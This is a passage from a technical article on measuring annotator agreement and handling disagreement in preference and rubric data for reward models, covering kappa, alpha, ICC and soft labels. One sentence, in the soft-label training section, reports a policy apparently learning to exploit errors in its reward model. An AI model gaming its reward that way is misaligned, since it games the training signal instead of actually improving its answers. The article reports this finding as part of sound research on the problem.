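$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so the same formula covers yes/no verdicts, ranked levels and numerical scores. For numerical scores, the measure is the squared difference between two ratings.

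Alpha depends heavily on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose two ratings of the same answer have an average squared difference of 0.5. If the answers range from terrible to excellent, two ratings drawn at random from the whole set might have an average squared difference of 4, which gives an alpha of 0.88. If the answers are all about equally good, that average might be 0.55, and alpha falls to 0.09 even though the raters are just as precise.

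In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored explanations of whether German claims were true. Their alpha for coherence was −0.043, which is slightly worse than chance agreement. Yet their coherence scores differed by only 0.46 points on average, and 92% of the pairs were within 1 point.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits total rubric scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

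$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The $\sigma^2$ terms are variances. The second measures differences in raters' overall strictness, and the third measures all other variation, such as one rater's dislike of a particular answer. In Lin's study of exam grading by judge models, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation, differences in strictness for 0.2%, and the remainder for 4.3%.

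On six questions for which the examiners had published no rubric, the ICC was only 0.466. The average gap between the judge models' highest and lowest scores for an answer was 0.080 of full marks, about the same as the 0.085 on questions with detailed criteria. But the six writers' scores were about five times closer together on the questions without a rubric, so the judges' disagreement made up a much larger share of the variation. The low ICC therefore doesn't show that the judges scored less consistently. Still, ordinary noise can easily reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores, so preference pairs built from such answers may be mislabeled.

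An ICC can also make data look better than they are. If a dataset mixes easy and hard prompts, scores will vary widely between prompts and the ICC will be high, even if raters can't tell two answers to the same prompt apart. For preference pairs, developers should therefore calculate the ICC within prompts.

The formula above measures absolute agreement, so it counts differences in strictness between raters as error. Another version measures consistency and excludes those differences, and it is enough for preference pairs derived from rubric scores if the same rater scores both answers in a pair.

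Finally, a reliability figure may describe one rater or the average of several. When Schmidt and colleagues' annotators graded documents from 0 to 4, alpha for a single grade was 0.571, but the ICC for the average of a document's grades was 0.802. Most of the difference comes from averaging. If one rating has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of about

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

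With $R = 0.571$ and three raters, this gives 0.80. Two projects could report 0.57 and 0.80 although their raters are equally consistent.

### Several raters and preference pairs

Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to three or more raters. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different items. Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs that match on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is calculated from how common each verdict is overall.

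If the two answers in a preference pair appear in random order and raters can't declare a tie, each position wins about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40, and 90% gives 0.80, so kappa adds no information beyond raw agreement.

| Judgment | Suitable statistic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no criterion, two raters | Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa | A rare verdict lowers kappa |
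| Yes/no criterion, several raters | Raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, or alpha if ratings are missing | The same |
| Levels of quality | Quadratic-weighted kappa, or alpha for ranked levels | Answers of similar quality lower both |
| Total rubric score | ICC within prompts | One rater and an average of several give different figures |
| Preference pair | Raw agreement or Fleiss' kappa | A tie option changes the chance level |
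| Preference with strength | Quadratic-weighted kappa, plus raw agreement on the winner | The weights ignore which answer wins |

In the last row, for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the scale runs from −3 to 3, so ratings of 1 and 3 favour the same answer, while −1 and 1 favour different ones. Quadratic weights depend only on the distance between ratings, so they penalise a disagreement between 1 and 3 at least as much as one between −1 and 1, although only the latter affects the label.

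*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) measures agreement on both the criteria and the preference pairs derived from them. Four judge models labelled 2,400 legal answers. Their raw agreement on whether an answer was faithful to its sources was 84.3%, but Fleiss' kappa was lower for faithfulness than for the other properties, as one would expect if most answers were faithful. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs from each judge's labels, the pairs were largely the same across judges.

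### How filtering raises kappa

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report three values of quadratic-weighted kappa for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, one for each stage of filtering:

| Data | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.489 |
| Only the three closest ratings for each pair, and no pairs where these span more than 2 points | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs whose average rating rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

The raters' judgments stay the same, but the calculation includes different ones each time, and the first filter selects those that are close together. In an extreme case, three raters who tossed coins instead of reading the answers would be unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs. If a developer kept only those pairs, agreement would be perfect and kappa would be 1, but the labels would still be random.

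The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* clearly agreed more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.489 before any filtering. Agreement rose after filtering, but the later figures don't show how much of the rise came from removing careless ratings and how much from removing reasonable disagreement.

The second filter removes pairs with an average near 0. Raters often disagree about the winner of these pairs, so removing them raises kappa. Because these pairs lie in the middle of the scale, removing them also spreads out the remaining data, which raises kappa in the same way that a wider range of answers raises alpha.

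The final figure of 0.878 therefore measures agreement only among the ratings left after filtering, on the 7,118 remaining pairs. The better figure for how well these raters agree on a typical pair is 0.489. The 0.878 figure also doesn't give the chance that a new rater would agree with a label. To estimate that, the developer would need at least one extra rating per pair that wasn't used in the filtering.

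Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take 0.878 as a sign of good reliability because it is higher than the 0.791 for the earlier helpfulness ratings of the same answers. The comparison is fair only if the helpfulness ratings were filtered just as strictly.

Filtering can still improve training data, because the remaining labels are probably right more often. But the 352 validation pairs passed through the same filters, so a reward model is likely to be more accurate on them than on unfiltered pairs, where the better answer is less obvious.

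### Does agreement limit a model's accuracy?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as an upper limit for models, so if experts agree with each other on 71% of pairs, no model can be expected to do better than 71%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that can be used to check this reasoning. It contains preferences between long reports that AI systems wrote after searching the web. Three experts from a group of 16 judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority decided the label.

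The pairs were deliberately difficult to judge. Reviewers and a language model first removed reports with obvious factual errors or poor citations, and the experts saw only the two best reports for each question. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation, at 0.503, and lowest for the arts, at 0.348.

Lv and colleagues used the labels to train a language model that writes a rubric for each question. When a judge model scored new pairs of reports with these rubrics, it gave the report the experts preferred the higher score 65.68% of the time. The researchers describe 71.4% as "a practical upper bound" and conclude that their method closes most of the gap to it.

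However, the 71.4% is how often two experts agree with each other, while the 65.68% is how often the model agrees with the majority of three experts. A majority is usually more reliable than one person, so a good model can agree with it more often than two experts agree with each other. How much more often depends on why the experts disagree, and two simple explanations imply very different amounts.

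In the first, every pair has a better report, and each expert misses it at the same rate, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $r$ is the chance that an expert is right, then

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.714, \quad \text{so} \quad r = 0.827$$

The majority of three is right when all three experts are right or exactly two are:

$$r^3 + 3r^2(1-r) = 0.921$$

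A perfect model, which always picks the better report, would therefore match the majority label on about 92% of pairs.

In the second explanation, some pairs have an obvious winner that every expert picks, and on the rest the experts are in effect tossing coins. If $c$ is the share of clear pairs, then

$$c + \frac{1-c}{2} = 0.714, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 0.428$$

The best possible model would match the label on all the clear pairs, which are 42.8% of the total. The labels on the other pairs are effectively coin tosses, so it would match half of them, adding 28.6%. Its accuracy would therefore be 71.4%, the ceiling that Lv and colleagues propose.

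The published figures fit both explanations equally well. Both predict that the three experts will be unanimous on 57.1% of pairs, close to the reported 57.8%. The predictions are identical because three votes between two reports are either unanimous or split two to one, so the rate of pairwise agreement between experts determines the share of unanimous pairs.

The two explanations are also the extreme cases. Suppose a share $m$ of all suitable experts would choose the more popular report in a pair. Two experts then agree on that pair with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and a model that chooses the more popular report matches one expert with probability $m$. The first probability is never higher than the second, and they are equal only if the experts are unanimous or evenly split. The ceiling therefore cannot be lower than the 71.4% agreement rate. If the experts judge independently, the ceiling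 for matching the majority of three is between 71.4% and 92.1%.

An accuracy of 65.68% covers 73% of the distance from guessing to the lower ceiling, but only 37% of the distance to the higher one. The true ceiling is probably between the two. Agreement differs between topics, so experts don't have the same error rate on every pair, and selecting good reports must have produced some near-ties. But experts reading two long reports will also miss things that a more careful reader would catch.

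### Models that exceed human agreement

Models can agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who gave yes/no labels. The chance of a "yes" rose with one measured quantity, but each label also had a large random element. A simple model trained on 1,000 of these labels reached an average kappa of 0.35 with each annotator on new items, while the annotators reached 0.16 with each other. The model agreed more because it had learned the underlying tendency and always chose the more likely label, while random noise affected every label from both annotators.

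The advantage disappears if the annotators rely on enough information that the model doesn't have. Even in the basic simulation, the model tended to do worse in runs where the annotators agreed less. Agreement helps predict how well a model will do, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the model's performance.

In the search study by Schmidt and colleagues, two annotators agreed 74.2% of the time on whether a document was useful, while scores based on a judge model agreed with a single annotator 78.4% of the time. For the image labels in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, a judge model's kappa with each of four people was between 0.53 and 0.58, similar to their kappa with each other. Its kappa with their majority label was 0.73, higher than for any two people. The judge was the same in both comparisons, so the increase came from comparing it with a steadier label.

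Uncertain labels sometimes keep achievable accuracy low. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) considers labels that are each only 60% certain. Expected accuracy is then 60% for both people and machines, and the chance of scoring above 80% on 100 such items is almost zero. A model can still score above 60% by luck on a small test set, where scores from 50% to 70% are common.

Accuracy against human labels can also underestimate how often a model is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement with the combined human label is a lower bound on true accuracy under one main condition: when the human label is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the right answer than the same wrong one. With two possible answers, the model must be right on more than half of the pairs that the human majority gets wrong. A model trained on the same people's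 judgments may not meet this condition. If the experts tend to overrate long reports, the model can learn to overrate them too, and it will then be wrong on the same pairs.

### Data that would locate the ceiling

The easiest way to narrow the range for the deep-research reports would be to collect more votes on some of the pairs. With five experts per pair, the two explanations no longer predict the same pattern:

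| Votes | Independent errors | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 39% | 46% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 18% |
| 3 to 2 | 20% | 36% |

Many four-to-one splits would point to a high ceiling, because they suggest that one expert made a mistake on a pair with a fairly clear winner, while many three-to-two splits would point to a low ceiling. A few hundred pairs would be enough to distinguish the two patterns.

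Checking a model of rater error against how often all the raters agree is a weak test with only three raters, even if there are three possible verdicts. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, assumes that raters err independently and calculates from a pairwise agreement of 0.717 that a rater is right 83.9% of the time. It then confirms that this model predicts how often all three raters agree, which was 59.0%. Independent errors predict 59.2%, but a model in which raters agree on clear cases and toss a coin between two of the verdicts on the rest predicts 57.5%. Both predictions are so close to the observed rate that it gives little support to either model.

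In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected five judgments per comparison from professional designers who ranked AI-generated designs. They point out that the same overall disagreement can come from random ratings, a weak shared preference, or groups of designers with opposite tastes. Before training a model, they therefore check how large the majorities are as well as the average agreement.

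More votes reveal how evenly experts split on a pair, but not whether the split is stable. Half of the experts might always prefer one report and half the other, or each expert might waver. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. Asking the same raters twice can:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

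$D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree on a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater contradicts their own earlier judgment of the same pair. $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement, from 0 for none to 1 for an even split in which no rater changes their choice. In the deep-research data, different experts disagree 28.6% of the time. There would be no sign of lasting disagreement if experts also reversed their own choices 28.6% of the time, and all of the disagreement would be lasting if they never did. The formula assumes that experts judge the pair afresh the second time instead of remembering their first choice.

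Forced choices also hide cases in which a rater has no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain reveals how common these cases are, but repeating judgments does not, so a developer who wants complete information needs both. The researchers tested the formulas only on simulated data.

Few projects collect or publish the data these tests require. *Consistency is Key* (2023) finds that language researchers very rarely report how consistent raters are with themselves, although such reporting is common in some areas of medicine. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that preference datasets that keep each rater's label are also scarce. One exception is MultiPref, which has two judgments from crowdworkers and two from screened experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons.

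### Conventional thresholds

Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch based these boundaries on their own opinion and gave no evidence for them.

Other conventions lead to different verdicts. The deep-research experts' kappa of 0.428 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and "fair to good" on Fleiss' scale. Krippendorff relies on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, draws tentative conclusions from 0.667 upwards, and discards anything lower. With this many pairs and three votes on each, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical, so Lv and colleagues' dataset falls in the range that Krippendorff would discard.

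No fixed kappa cutoff could work for every project, because kappa depends on more than the quality of the raters. If raters are right 85% of the time, make independent, evenly spread mistakes, and see every verdict equally often, their kappa is 0.49 with two possible verdicts and 0.66 with five. That moves them from "moderate" to "substantial" with no gain in accuracy. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. One project found 87% agreement between therapists, which would be a kappa of 0.74 if two verdicts were equally common but 0.28 if one made up 90% of the total. This makes the 87% hard to compare with the kappa of 0.142 from a project on Islamic ethics.

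Agreement statistics can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, a kappa of 0.428 on preference pairs means that about 17% of labels from a single expert are wrong. Taking the majority of three experts reduces this to about 8%, and the majority of five to about 4%. If most of the disagreement comes from near-ties, extra votes would reduce errors much less, and the money would be better spent on new pairs. The acceptable error rate depends on the subject. An 8% error rate may be acceptable for pairs that differ in tone, but it would be far too high for pairs that differ in the dose of a drug.

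## Why do experts disagree, and how can labels carry that disagreement?

Extra votes make a label more accurate only if the disagreement comes from mistakes. Raters also disagree for other reasons, which need different remedies. Suppose two teachers judge the message telling a pupil that 18/84 is simplified "but not fully":

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One teacher misreads the pupil's answer and marks the message as incorrect | Another judgment |
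| Different strictness | One teacher passes nearly every message and the other passes few | Having the same teacher judge both messages in a pair |
| Ambiguous criterion | They disagree about whether "encouraging" requires praise | Rewording the criterion |
| Missing context | They make different assumptions about what the pupil has already learned | Adding the information |
| Different views of good work | One wants a hint, and the other wants the pupil to find the next step alone | Recording both views |

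In all five cases, the data show only a split vote.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to measure where disagreement comes from. They analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

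A statistical model divided the variation in these judgments into three parts:

| Part | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Physician (some say "met" more often than others) | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are easier to meet than others) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to the individual case and conclude that disagreement is mostly case-specific. But their model has no separate term for the case, so this figure also includes differences that physicians agree on, such as when they all pass one answer and all fail another.

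The published figures allow a rough correction. For yes/no judgments, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two raters disagree. A 22% disagreement rate therefore gives a variance of 0.11, about 61% of the total of 0.18. Differences in strictness account for 2.4 of those 61 percentage points, and neither strictness nor the criterion explains the other 58 or so. The remaining 23 points of the "everything else" part come from differences between cases on which physicians agree.

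Strictness therefore explains only about 4% of the disagreement. Similarly, discarding the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases will split physicians. The choice of criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Criteria that call for a value judgment split physicians slightly more often, but their wording and the length of the text together explained only about 1% of the variation. Predictions based on a language model's encoding of the text's meaning were no better than chance.

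These percentages partly reflect the small number of votes. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians voted, so whether they split is largely luck. Suppose half of all cases had a 10% chance of a split and the other half had a 35% chance. Knowing which half a case was in would explain only 9% of the variation in whether physicians split. A feature can therefore matter in practice even if it explains just a few percent of the variation.

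### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Missing context is one such feature. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these tags:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
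| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when the conversation left out relevant information. For example, if a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning whether she is pregnant, one physician may accept a general answer while another expects a question about pregnancy first. Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no settled answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good response should tell the user this.

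The comparison was observational. Conversations with missing information may also have had criteria that were harder to judge, and the analysis didn't adjust for this. A better test would add the missing information to the same conversations and ask physicians to judge the answers again.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate slips from lasting differences of opinion. Slips could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For borderline abnormal samples, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

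### Disagreement about general requests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement about everyday chatbot answers. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs for which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. These were the most common:

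| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Disagreement over a pair can have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disputed pairs, and most of the other causes are things reasonable people disagree about. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the raters. If one answer is longer and also contains a subtle mistake, a reader can't tell whether the length or the mistake divided the raters.

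A rubric settles many of these disputes in advance. If it gives no points for brevity, two raters who disagree about length can give the same scores. Their agreement rises because the rubric's author has made the choice for them, but users may still disagree about which answer they want.

### Do raters always have a preference?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person had no opinion to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data also contain non-attitudes, along with preferences that raters make up on the spot. They think developers should check for both before deciding how to combine votes.

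In PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies from 0 to 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. But they had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

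Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters scored harm about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may mainly select strict raters. The researchers didn't test whether filtering produces a better model.

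Unstable ratings also don't prove that a preference is unstable. Someone who rates an answer 87 one day and 54 another may still choose it over a worse answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between answers of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences. They are more concerned about judgments of harm, neutrality and other contested values.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that disagreement often contains information that developers throw away. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can mean the independence of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. They had 20 Malaysian participants judge answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer,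 so keeping only the most popular answer would discard at least one that most of its raters found acceptable.

The 79% figure can't show whether participants recognised several valid points of view or were simply easy to satisfy. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-accepted answer. Their written reasons are better evidence, and some participants defended a discarded answer on coherent local or practical grounds.

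Each group could be right about different pairs, and asking the same raters again, as Saravanan and colleagues proposed, would help show which group is right about which pair. But even raters who repeat their choices may have understood the question differently from one another. One may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", while another takes it to mean "supportive".

### What each remedy assumes

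A developer with a two-to-one vote has four main options:

| Remedy | What happens to the pair | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop disputed pairs | The program leaves it out | Disputed pairs teach little or nothing |
| Take the majority | It counts as much as a unanimous pair | The dissenting vote is a mistake |
| Weight by reliability | Votes from more reliable raters count for more | There is one right answer, and some raters find it more often |
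| Keep a soft label | The label records that two thirds preferred A | The share of votes is worth learning |

Dropping pairs also changes which topics the model learns about. Dropping every disputed HealthBench case would remove 28% of the cases with missing information, compared with 13% of those without uncertainty. The model would train on fewer examples of situations where it most needs to learn when to ask a question.

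### The best reward gap for a soft label

A soft label changes the reward gap that training aims for. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B, and let $d$ be the reward for A minus the reward for B. The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use this loss as one of their baselines. To find the value of $d$ that minimises it, take the slope:

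$$L'(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(d) = p$, which means that the model's predicted chance of A winning equals A's share of the votes. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This quantity is called the log-odds. If two of three raters prefer A, the log-odds are $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The slope is negative below this value and positive above it, so training pulls the gap towards 0.69 from both sides.

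With a hard label, $p$ is 1 and the slope is $\sigma(d) - 1$. This is negative for every $d$, so a larger gap always lowers the loss and training pushes the gap up without limit.

| Reward gap | Loss with soft label (2/3) | Loss with hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.002 |

With the soft label, a gap of 3 gives a higher loss than scoring the answers equally. The same holds for DPO, where $d$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' log-probability changes. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss for a two-to-one vote is lowest when, for example, A has become twice as probable as before and B half as probable.

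A unanimous vote of three still gives $p = 1$, the same as a hard label, although a fourth rater might have disagreed. A developer can allow for this by adding one imaginary vote to each side. A vote of 3 to 0 then becomes 4 to 1, and the best gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

A reward model rarely reaches the best gap for each pair, because it learns from thousands of pairs at once and training stops early.

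### Soft labels in training

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, some with soft labels and others with majority labels. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on RewardBench and PPE-P, which both test how well reward models predict preferences.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
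| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels didn't consistently help the reward model pick the better answer, but on PPE-P they made its predicted probabilities more accurate. They also helped when Fang and colleagues used the reward models trained on MultiPref for reinforcement learning and scored the resulting answers with a separate, stronger reward model. With majority labels, the scores soon fell, which suggests that the language model had learned to exploit errors in its reward model. The researchers don't report the same decline with soft labels.

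However, a reward model trained on soft labels may not learn which new pairs people will dispute. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on majority labels and another on every rater's vote, which has much the same effect as soft labels. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the average predicted chance that the chosen answer wins was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all votes. But training on all votes narrowed the gap between the two answers' scores on agreed and disputed pairs alike. When the researchers used a small gap to predict dispute, neither model did better than chance.

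Models that predict both an average reward and a spread did better. Zhang and colleagues' version scored 0.615 at identifying disputed MultiPref pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.438 for the ordinary model trained on all votes. It also picked the preferred answer slightly more often.

Preference pairs alone don't determine the spread, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by also having stronger models label individual answers as poor, normal or good. With these labels, RewardBench accuracy for the HelpSteer3 model rose from 79.4% to as much as 83.8%, though some of the gain may come from the stronger models' knowledge rather than from a better account of disagreement.

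### Weighting raters by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. They adapt a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979:

1. The program makes an initial estimate of the true preference for each pair.
2. It estimates how often each rater matches those preferences, including how often they wrongly call a tie.
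3. It estimates the true preferences again, giving more weight to raters who matched more often.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The program then drops pairs that it classifies as ties and gives more weight in DPO to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

The method assumes that each pair has a true preference, which Huang and colleagues describe as a statistical summary and not necessarily an objective fact. But the assumption still affects the result. Suppose 70 raters like short answers and 30 like detailed ones. Even if all 100 are consistent, the program will tend to rate the 30 as unreliable and reduce their influence further.

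The pair weights also have a limited effect. The formula gives every pair at least half the maximum weight, even if the raters split evenly. A lower weight only weakens the training signal from a disputed pair. The loss still falls as the gap grows, whereas a soft label sets a finite target for the gap.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with DPO on MultiPref, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The scores are win rates on Arena Hard:

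| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| DPO without the pairs on which raters were least confident | 45.2% |
| Full reliability method | 46.6% |
| Without the reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Without the pair weights | 45.4% |

Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. These also raised the share of pairs classified as ties from 12% to 29%, so part of the benefit may come from dropping unclear pairs. Removing the pairs with the least confident raters alone achieved about half the gain. With a different starting model, Qwen2.5, the full method lowered the Arena Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

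### Dropping criteria that a judge applies inconsistently

A judge model may pick a winner about as often when people disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues found that one did so in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. Inconsistency within or between judge models is therefore a different problem from disagreement among people. Two studies from late 2026 address this inconsistency, but both use rubric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, and neither tests preference pairs.

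In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for criteria on which the same judge model gives inconsistent verdicts. For each prompt, the model being trained writes 16 answers, and the judge gives five verdicts on each answer for every criterion. A criterion reliably separates two answers if one gets five passes and the other gets five fails, but if every answer gets two or three passes, the differences are probably noise.

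The program estimates what share of the variation in the average verdicts comes from real differences between answers. It keeps a criterion if there is at least a 55% chance that this share is half or more. It also keeps every criterion worth at least 8 points in either direction, so that noise can't remove the most important ones.

The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. Scoring at the end used all the criteria.

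| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | PRBench | PRBench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.2% | 39.6% | 18.7% |
| Same number removed at random | 43.1% | 38.9% | 12.3% |
| Unreliable ones removed | 49.7% | 43.0% | 20.8% |

Removing criteria at random made the model worse, so the benefit comes from choosing which ones to remove. It also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 40% instead of 55%, the filter removed few criteria and the model scored 46.7% on HealthBench. At 70%, the filter removed about a quarter of the criteria and the score fell to 44.6%, lower than the score without a filter.

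A judge can be consistent without being accurate. When Yin and colleagues set the judge to always choose its most probable output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15% compared with careful reasoning. In a separate comparison on PRBench, they report that filtering raised agreement with experts from 72.2% to 95.9%. Filtering alone can't explain this rise, because the judge's errors fell from 27.8% of decisions to 1.8%, while the filter dropped only about 15% of decisions. Either the judge's other verdicts or the experts' labels must have differed between the two conditions.

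The blind comparison is more convincing. Experts compared 100 pairs of HealthBench answers without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred the model trained with the filter in 72 pairs and the one trained without it in 9. On PRBench, the result was 79 to 18.

### Dropping answers on which two judges disagree

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) drops answers instead of criteria. Two judge models rate each answer from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric. Each judge assigns probabilities to the five ratings, and the judge whose probabilities are more concentrated gets more weight. If the two ratings differ by more than a set amount, the answer has no direct effect on training.

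They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on the English part of HealthBench:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, dropping disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, dropping disputed answers | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges was no better than using the best one alone unless the program also dropped disputed answers. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the final grader, which could have favoured the winning method, but that method also came first when an unrelated model regraded the answers.

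The result depends on the threshold here too. With DeepSeek and Gemini on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the score was 0.314 when the program kept every answer and 0.330 when it dropped answers whose ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The score was 0.301 with a 25% threshold and 0.273 with a 35% threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using questions from the same benchmark they used for the final test, and their confidence intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. They did repeat the training five times for a science test, where the method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but that difference isn't statistically significant.

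Liu and colleagues also warn that dropping disputed answers could exclude cases where one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses. If only one judge notices the dangerous bicarbonate dose, the two ratings may differ so much that the program sets the answer aside instead of penalising it.

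## How can a rubric's validity be tested?

Judges can apply a rubric consistently and still reward the wrong answers if its criteria are flawed. A developer therefore needs evidence that better answers score higher. This evidence can come from having experts review the criteria, comparing scores with an outside standard such as expert choices or later outcomes, or scoring answers that someone has deliberately made better or worse.

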